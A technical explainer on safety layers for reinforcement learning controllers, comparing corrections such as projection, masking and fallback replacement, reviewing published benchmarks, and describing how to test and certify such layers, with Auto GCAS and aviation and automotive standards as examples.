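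Projection, like the predictive filter, makes the smallest correction now, which can force much larger ones later. After −0.94 m/s², the cart's only safe action is full braking, whereas after −2 m/s² the agent can choose anything from −2 to −0.60 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few rejected proposals in a row left very few safe actions. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the safe range.

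### Which correction suits which verification method

A correction is practical only if the verification method supplies the information that the correction requires. Fallback replacement requires one safe action, projection requires constraints that an optimiser can handle, and masking requires a description of all safe actions in the current state.

| Verification method | Natural correction | Other options |
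|---|---|---|
| Precomputed invariant set | projection, since a polytope and linear dynamics give linear conditions on the action | all the others, if the set of safe actions has a simple shape |
| Online reachability analysis | replacement by the stored fallback manoeuvre | projection, if the reachable sets keep the action as a variable |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | replacement by the action with the highest worst-case value | projection, with the value function as a barrier function |
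| Filter based on MPC | projection, which is part of the method | replacement by the stored plan when the solver fails |

When the list of actions is short, masking works with any method that can check every action in time. Krasowski and colleagues describe a variant by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) in which the agent ranks several actions and the layer executes the highest-ranked safe one. This follows the agent's ranking without computing the whole set of safe actions.

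Projecting an unsafe action to the closest safe one is not always the best correction. Krasowski and colleagues cite Fisac and colleagues' argument that moving as far as possible from failure works better than projection in uncertain real environments. They also recommend pairing every projection with a fallback controller, because small numerical errors made some of their optimisation problems unsolvable.

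### What the agent should learn from

A reinforcement learning agent learns from records of the form (state, action, next state, reward). When the layer changes the action, it is not obvious which action to record. Suppose the agent proposes +2 at (5, 4), the layer brakes at −2 instead, and the cart reaches (3.25, 3) with reward r. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options for the record, which they call learning tuples.

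| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | +2 | r |
| Adaption penalty | +2 | r minus a penalty |
| Safe action | −2 | r |
| Both | +2 in one record, −2 in another | r minus a penalty, and r |

The next state is always (3.25, 3), because that is where the cart went.

Whether to store the proposed or the executed action depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) assume that their current policy produced the recorded actions. This assumption fails when the executed action is one the policy would rarely propose, so Bejarano et al. insist on storing the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen by any source, including the layer.

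Recording the proposed action amounts to treating the layer as part of the environment. The agent then learns that +2 at (5, 4) slows the cart down, which is true as long as the layer is in place. But it cannot learn which rejected proposals were worse. With projection, 0, +1 and +2 all become −0.94 and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

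Aliasing matters most for algorithms that improve the policy by following a gradient through a critic, a network that predicts the return of each action. An accurate critic predicts the same return for all proposals above −0.94, so the gradient there is zero and the policy does not change. With several actuators, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the edge of the safe set is zero, so the agent can still learn to move along the edge.

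Designers can instead treat the projection as the last step of the policy and compute gradients through it, but the problem remains. On the cart, the projected action is the smaller of a and −0.94, so its derivative is also zero for every rejected a. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both formulations. For algorithms such as A2C, which choose actions at random and whose critic rates only states, the individual updates are also identical. For deterministic policies the updates differ, and in the experiments aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy. One reason is that, with the projection outside the policy, the critic's errors can leave some slope where the exact function is flat. With suitable additional terms in the training objective, however, putting the projection inside the policy matched or outperformed the alternative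 in a range of environments.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as

w |a − a_exec|².

For a proposal of +2, projection corrects the action by 2.94 m/s², so the slope of the penalty is 5.9w and pushes the policy towards the safe range. A constant penalty is the same for 0 and +2, so it gives no such direction and helps only when the agent happens to try a safe action and receives no penalty. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none.

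The penalty need not reduce the final policy's performance, because the policy can always propose the action that the layer would have executed, which produces the same motion without a penalty. During training, though, an agent explores by adding random noise to its actions, and near the limit many of these noisy proposals are unsafe. To avoid the penalty, the agent then stays further inside the safe range than the task requires.

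### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues tested most of these combinations, but they paired masking only with the naive tuple, and fallback replacement only with the naive and adaption penalty tuples. They used two tasks. In the first, the agent balances an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables and one action. In the second, it keeps a drone hovering at a fixed point. The drone moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables, two actions and disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s² in its acceleration. Within each task, all corrections used the same precomputed robust control invariant set, so differences in the results come from the corrections, not the safety check.

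They trained agents with five algorithm configurations: TD3 and SAC, which are off-policy and use continuous actions; DQN, which is off-policy and uses discrete actions; and PPO in a continuous and a discrete version. They ran every combination with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone.

No protected agent violated a constraint on either task. Unprotected agents still violated constraints after training had converged. Protected agents also started with higher rewards and converged about as fast or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to explore.

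The corrections differed more clearly on the drone. The table shows average rewards over 30 test flights with the layer on, for four of the five configurations, with the intervention rate in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Correction | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Sampled replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
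| Sampled replacement, penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Fallback replacement | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) |
| Fallback replacement, penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.19 (1%) | −0.20 (5%) | −0.17 (4%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| Projection, penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (49%) |

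Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performs best on average, which in their main comparison means replacement by sampling. The four columns support this. Without a penalty, sampled replacement averages −0.22, fallback replacement −0.27 and projection −0.28. Fallback replacement was hardly better than projection until the penalty raised its average to −0.22. A layer that can only supply a fallback action is therefore unlikely to have the advantage without the penalty.

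The penalty improved the reward in eight of the twelve pairs, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. It also reduced the intervention rate in eight pairs, left it unchanged in three and raised it slightly in one. A constant penalty was enough in these tasks, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, and that an agent could learn to avoid the penalty while neglecting the task.

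Recording the executed action made PPO perform much worse. With sampled replacement, the discrete version fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the layer changed 82% of its actions instead of 2%. The off-policy algorithms were barely affected: TD3 scored −0.18 instead of −0.19, and SAC stayed at −0.15. Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the training curves that recording executed actions helps when the layer uses projection. In the test flights, this was true of TD3 and SAC but not of PPO, so the algorithm predicts the effect better here than the type of correction does. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

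Masking gave mixed results on the drone. With TD3 it reached −0.16, better than any entry in that column, but with continuous PPO it scored −0.43. A likely cause is that the mask must be a box, which fits the drone's set of safe actions badly and so excludes many of them.

These results come from two small tasks in which the goal is a resting state well inside the safe set, so an action that keeps the system safe often also brings it closer to the goal. In traffic, where driving faster is both more useful and more dangerous, a random safe action could be a poor substitute for the agent's proposal. The PPO rewards also have standard deviations of up to 0.16, which is larger than many of the differences in the table. TD3 converged fastest of all unprotected agents in training but scored −0.90 in the test flights, so the comparison among protected agents is more trustworthy than the comparison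 with unprotected ones.

### Masks for more general sets of safe actions

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended continuous masking from boxes to convex sets. They propose three masks:

- The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks the distance from c by the ratio of the safe length to the full length of that line.
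- The generator mask requires a safe set in the form of a zonotope. The agent chooses the coefficients β of the generators, and the system executes c + Gβ.
- The distributional mask sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and draws from what remains.

The experiments trained PPO with ten seeds per configuration and compared the masks with sampled replacement. In the walking task, the constraint is a limit on total joint power rather than a safety requirement.

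| Task | Allowed share of actions | No correction | Sampled replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | +19 | −14 |
| Hover, drone in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Hover, drone in 3D | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walk on two legs | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | too slow to test |

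Masking was no better than replacement on the drones, which fits the earlier benchmark, but it was far better on the other two tasks. Stolz and colleagues suggest from the first three tasks that masking has an advantage when the share of allowed actions is not too small. The walking robot does not fit a simple rule of this kind, because it had the smallest share of all and masking was still far better. Another explanation is that hovering tolerates an occasional random safe action, while walking needs coordinated joint movements.

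The generator mask increased the computing time by a factor of 1.6, the ray mask by 2.7 and sampled replacement by 2.5. The distributional mask increased it by a factor of about 170 on the walking robot. All these masks need the set of safe actions, or a convex part of it, at every step. They don't compute this set themselves, which is often the harder problem.

### Safety layers that let gradients through

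Some learning algorithms use a differentiable simulator to compute how a small change in the action would change the reward. This gradient is a more precise learning signal than trial and error provides, but it has to pass through the safety layer. By the chain rule, the layer multiplies the gradient by ∂a_exec/∂a, the sensitivity of the executed action to the proposed one.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) compare projection and the ray mask in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* by how sensitive the executed action is to the proposed one. Under projection, the sensitivity loses at least one dimension whenever the layer intervenes, so on the cart, which has only one, it is zero. The ray mask preserves all dimensions. The centre of the cart's safe range is −1.47, which is 0.53 from the upper safe limit and 3.47 from the largest action. For proposals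 above the centre, the sensitivity is therefore 0.53/3.47, or 0.15, which gives the agent a weak signal where projection gives none.

However, the ray mask also changes safe actions, such as a proposal of −1.2, which becomes −1.43. Walter and colleagues therefore replace the linear scaling with a hyperbolic one, which maps −1.2 to −1.22 and moves unsafe proposals close to the limit. The mask then behaves almost like projection, and its gradient far outside the safe range is nearly as weak as projection's. To compensate, they add a term proportional to |a_exec − a|² to the training objective, which serves the same purpose as the penalty above.

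They tested these layers on a pendulum, a drone and a household energy system with a battery and a heat pump. With the modified layers, training with simulator gradients matched or exceeded the returns of unprotected training. However, the approach depends on the simulator. Even without a layer, the gradient-based algorithm did much worse than PPO on the energy system, probably because random fluctuations made its gradients unreliable.

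### Choosing the replacement with the task in mind

A correction that ignores the task can keep a robot safe but leave it stuck. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this for small discrete problems. The Dyna-Q algorithm learns a table of action values and a model of the environment, and uses the model for simulated practice.

The shield checks whether the agent's policy remains safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the part of the value table that covers nearby states and updates the copy with simulated steps in which the shield is active. The agent then picks its action from the updated copy. This choice accounts for the shield's later interventions, which ordinary action replacement does not.

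In one test, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned on a small grid. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", the agent stayed safe but never reached the goal. It also got stuck with the predictive shield at N = 0. With N = 1, it found a way round averaging 6% longer than the shortest path, and with N = 2, 5% longer. Computing time per step rose from 1.15 to 1.76 s.

In another test, a gate stayed closed until the third step. The predictive shield's paths were about 5% longer than optimal, compared with 35% for an agent retrained with the gate. The simple shield did best because waiting at the gate happened to be the right choice.

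The grids had at most 49 cells. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle moving one cell per step could be in any of up to 25 cells after three steps, which leaves little room for a safe plan. They think it is unclear whether similar planning is feasible for continuous systems with many variables.

### Whether the agent comes to depend on the layer

Training an agent behind a layer doesn't reward it for learning what the layer already does. Suppose the cart's agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches the wall, and the layer uses projection without a penalty. Always proposing +2 then earns as much reward as any other policy, because the layer turns it into the fastest safe approach. If someone removes the layer at (5, 4), this policy drives the cart into the wall at 6 m/s.

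With fallback replacement, the same agent has an incentive to stay within the limits, because it brakes fully and loses time whenever a proposal is rejected. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes this effect for robots that compete in a touchdown game. The policies train and play with the same filter, and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The drone benchmark fits this explanation, since without a penalty, projection had the highest intervention rate in all four columns.

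The intervention rate is also a rough measure of how much the agent depends on the layer. If the layer never intervenes during a flight, the flight would have been the same without it. Discrete PPO with sampled replacement and a penalty came close, with a rate that rounds to zero. SAC with projection earned a good reward, but the layer changed half of its actions, so the agent and the layer produced that reward together. Krasowski and colleagues did not switch the layer off in these flights, and we can infer little from a low rate about rare situations in which the layer is essential.

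Masking makes the agent depend most strongly on the layer, because the mask converts the agent's output into an action. A masked agent that has learned to output 0 at (5, 4) brakes at 1.47 m/s², but without the mask it would coast into the wall. The walking robot's generator mask converts 36 coefficients into six joint commands, so the robot can't execute the agent's output without it.

Bejarano et al. see no problem with the agent depending on the layer as long as the layer stays on after training. That is reasonable, since an agent without the layer has no safety guarantee. But Walter and colleagues explain that an agent trained without the layer may settle on a solution that passes through unsafe states and never learn a safe alternative. If the layer is added later and blocks that solution, performance can collapse. Bejarano et al.'s drone, for example, tracked its path poorly.

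Training with the layer need not limit the agent's final return. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent behind a safety filter can reach the same return in the limit as one trained with the safety constraints, even though its own objective does not include safety. If the layer is conservative, the agent can only reach the best return possible with the actions the layer allows. *FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety to a filter, but learns that filter. It has a similar result for a perfect filter, which the learned one only approximates, so the result does not guarantee anything about the deployed controller.

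An agent can also depend on one version of the layer. If engineers raise the cart's disturbance bound from 0 to ±0.2 m/s² after training, the limit at (5, 4) moves from −0.94 to −1.46. The old agent is still safe with the new layer, but the layer rejects proposals that the agent learned to rely on, and the mapping from a masked agent's outputs to actions changes. Engineers should therefore continue training with the new layer before judging the agent's performance.

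## Testing a safety layer before relying on it

A finished safety layer usually comes with a proof about a model and a record of trials without accidents. The person approving it needs to know whether the proof applies to the real machine and how much evidence the trials add. Approval takes six checks, done in order because each relies on the earlier ones. A layer that fails a check should go back to its designers before the next one begins.

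### The start state and the code

First, the system must start inside the safe set, since every proof in the earlier sections assumes this. The layer should verify its fallback from the worst state that fits the sensor readings, and give the agent control only if this succeeds. The cart, for example, needs 4 m to stop from (3.5, 4), so no layer can keep it safe from there. The layer must repeat the test after every restart, for instance if the computer reboots while the vehicle is moving.

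The standards organisation ASTM makes a similar demand for unmanned aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) permits designers to use a layer only within its coverage,

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Rᵢ is the set of states in which engineers have shown that fallback i works, and Mⱼ is the set in which monitor j detects trouble. Suppose the cart's sensor has a range of 5 m. At 10 m from the wall and 6 m/s, the cart needs 9 m to stop, so the fallback works, but the wall is beyond the sensor's range, so the state is not covered. With several monitors and fallbacks, a state counts as covered if at least one of each works there, so the tester also has to check that the layer picks ones that work in that state.

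Second, the proof must cover the program that runs. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a solver accepts a plan once it meets the constraints within some tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 cm, the cart's plan may end 1 cm past the wall, so the designer has to tighten the constraints by more than the tolerance. Layers that simulate a fallback trajectory have a similar problem. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking the trajectory only at sampled times does not strictly prove it safe. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 1 m between samples taken every 0.1 s, so the check could miss a collision with a thin post. Shorter steps or a suitable margin solve this.

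A good practical test is to recheck the logged decisions with a second, independently written program that is slower but more precise. Every action the layer approved should also pass this check, and a single failure is enough to reject the layer. The tester should also compare the control period, disturbance bound and braking power in the code with those in the proof. For larger systems, Hobbs and colleagues describe compositional verification, in which engineers verify each component under stated assumptions about its inputs. For example, if the monitor assumes position errors below 0.1 m, the component that estimates the position has to guarantee that bound.

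### Deadlines and missing answers

Third, the worst-case computing time must fit into the control period. The tester should measure the time from the sensor reading to the motor command on the final computer, with all its other programs running. For a cart moving at 4 m/s, a 0.1 s delay missing from the model has the same effect as moving the obstacle 0.4 m closer. ASTM requires designers to quantify all such delays, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

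The solver tends to be slowest near the edge of the safe set, when there are many obstacles, or when it starts from a poor guess, so tests should cover these conditions. Even then, the true worst case may be slower than the longest measured time. If a filter makes two decisions per second and all 7,200 decisions in an hour-long test are on time, the true rate could still be about three late decisions per hour. A timer that stops the solver before the deadline is more reliable than any number of measurements.

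Fourth, a verified fallback action must be ready when the solver returns no usable answer. The tester should stop the solver, delay it, give it a problem with no solution, and make it return a non-numeric value. In each case, the stored fallback action must reach the motor within the same control period.

Sensors and other components can also fail. Hobbs and colleagues mention two common software checks: each component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal, and the layer tests whether incoming values are plausible. The right reaction to a failure depends on the system. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with wrong attitude data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot is then left without protection, which is acceptable for a trained pilot but not for an untested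 agent. A layer for an agent therefore needs another fallback that works without the failed component.

### The fallback and the switch on the real system

Fifth, testers must run the fallback on the real system, triggering it deliberately because it may rarely run in normal operation. For the cart, they would brake fully from every speed in the permitted range, with different loads and on wet and dry track. With disturbances of up to ±0.2 m/s², the cart should stop from 4 m/s within 4.44 m. If it takes 4.6 m, the model does not conform to the system and the layer fails the check, even if the wall was 10 m away.

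Sixth, the tester has to test switching between controllers. ASTM lists three transitions that a layer must support: from the agent to a fallback, from one fallback to another, and back to the agent. None of them may cause harmful jolts. The return to the agent needs particular attention, because a controller with memory may accumulate errors while the fallback is active and then produce a violent correction.

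Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two rules for returning control to the agent. An unlatched safety layer returns control as soon as its test permits, whereas a latched one waits for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Latching reduces chattering (rapid switching between the agent and the safety layer), but the agent goes longer without control.

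### What to record during trials

| Measurement | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Intervention rate | high: the layer is too conservative, or the agent depends on it; zero: the trials never tested the layer |
| Infeasible programs | any at all, if the proof says that a solution always exists |
| Missed deadlines | any after which the stored action did not run |
| Smallest margin reached | lower than the proof guarantees, even if nothing failed |
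| Progress at the task | the system stands still or keeps repeating the same movement |

The smallest margin is the most useful of these because it can reveal an error before an accident happens. With disturbances of ±0.2 m/s², the cart's margin d − v²/3.6 should never fall below zero. If it does, there is an error, even if the cart still stops in time because the disturbance happened to be mild during braking.

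A layer that always brakes passes every safety test, so the acceptance criteria should include a minimum level of task performance. The designers of Auto GCAS required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Robot operators may also switch off a layer that keeps stopping the robot for no reason.

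### Searching for an agent that defeats the layer

A guarantee that should hold for any agent needs tests with more than one. In their overview of learning methods, Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee for reinforcement learning without a model, so the layer cannot count on the agent to behave well. In adversarial testing, the tester looks for the actions and disturbances that bring the system closest to failure while the layer is active:

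minimise, over all proposals a₀, a₁, … and disturbances w₀, w₁, … in W, the smallest margin reached.

The tester can start with simple agents that always propose the largest action, choose at random or alternate between extremes. Next, an optimiser can search for the worst sequence of actions in simulation. The tester can also train an adversary by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for small margins. Finally, the tester should run the worst sequences on the real system, with a foam block in place of the wall.

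Even the simplest adversary, an agent that always proposes +2, can expose serious errors such as the sampling error of the cart's barrier layer. With α = 1 and no disturbance, the layer brakes the cart from (5, 4) at 1.5 to 1.8 m/s² for five periods, and the cart stops 9 cm from the wall. The layer then approves the next +2, as it does for any cart at rest, and the cart hits the wall 0.3 s later at 0.6 m/s. An agent trained to park and stay parked would not reveal this error in any number of trials.

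If the search finds a failure with disturbances inside W, the guarantee is wrong, and the engineers have to find the error in the proof or the code. If the failure needs a larger disturbance, it does not contradict the guarantee, but W may be too small to be realistic. A search that finds no failures does not prove that the layer is safe, since the optimiser may have missed the worst case. The search also does not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

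Human volunteers can provide variety too. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people of different skill levels tested a learned filter by driving in a realistic racing simulator. The filter made driving safer than it was without assistance, and was at least as robust as a conventional filter that intervenes at the last moment. This is a broader test than trials with a single agent, but most people try to drive well, so a search for the worst case is still necessary.

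### What failure-free trials prove

Suppose a layer completes n independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^{1/n} ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure in n trials and about 6.3/n with two.

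*Point of Recovery* (Shapiro) reports 103 test flights of Auto GCAS, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failure. If the recoveries were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.18% per recovery. But recoveries on the same flight share the aircraft, the weather and often the terrain. If we count flights instead, the bound is 2.9% per flight. The effective number of independent tests is probably between 103 and 1,670.

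The trials must also resemble later use, and they count only for the version tested. If engineers repair the layer after a failure, the count starts again at zero. If they try ten versions and keep the one that happened not to fail, the bound for that version is too low.

Trials alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit for commercial aviation of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. For automated driving, Hess and colleagues cite estimates that hundreds of millions of test miles would be needed. Such targets therefore require a proof, and trials serve mainly to test its assumptions.

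### Auto GCAS in service

Auto GCAS appears to have a longer published service record than any learned flight controller. Shapiro writes that by 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved four pilots. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

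Other aircraft are also getting the automatic ground collision avoidance system. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* dates its introduction on the F-35 to 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will soon fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler. Each version needs its own tests. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and asked the US Air Force to speed up the installation. In October, 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) described the software as still in testing.

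These results are impressive, but a count of saves does not give a success rate, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the recoveries that were unnecessary. Shapiro describes how the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s on the basis of incomplete accident data. When the pilot and physician Pete Mapes reviewed the data in 2003, he found that the study had no denominators, such as hours flown. Including them made it clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

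AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the deaths that occur when a controllable F-16 flies into the ground. Its saves alone can't confirm this figure. Even if there had been exactly twelve potential crashes and Auto GCAS had prevented them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it prevents at least 78% of such crashes.

The record also doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. Pilots avoid the ground themselves, so the system rarely has to act, whereas an exploring agent may need the layer constantly. If a layer fails in one of every 1,000 interventions, a pilot who needs it once in 1,000 hours will see a failure once in a million hours on average, while an agent that needs it 100 times an hour will see one every ten hours.

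### What the standards require

ASTM's standard describes nearly the same architecture as the earlier sections. The agent is a "complex function", meaning a component that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process. The standard surrounds it with a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that checks incoming data. Engineers must develop all four to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, and define a threshold that triggers recovery early enough to keep the aircraft within its limits. The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate, and warns against using a safety layer to make up for a badly designed complex function.

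The agent can remain unassured, and the 2021 edition is intended to let developers upgrade it after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. The examples of the architecture in its appendices include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts the flight control of an unmanned aircraft, but they are not records of systems in service.

However, the standard leaves a lot to the designer. It sets no failure rate of its own and excludes the integration of hardware and software. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

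The most general industrial standard is IEC 61508, which deals with the safety of control systems. ISO 26262 applies to faults in road vehicles, and ISO 21448 to hazards that arise when a vehicle has no fault but its intended function is inadequate. IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 cover machinery. According to Hess and colleagues, all these standards require developers to show that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For automated driving, the rules also require the system to detect when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for and to start a controlled fallback.

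Two newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800 gives a framework for AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends supervision functions that keep an AI system within defined limits. According to Hess and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not analyse how particular safety filters contribute to functional safety, and the filters' role in certification is still unclear.

Learned components are the hardest part of a safety layer to test. ASTM requires assurance for the monitor and the recovery function, so a neural value function that decides when to intervene needs evidence that the agent does not need. The standard does not rule out such a network, but its requirements give no method for producing this evidence. A designer can avoid the problem by using networks only to propose manoeuvres that an assured program verifies.
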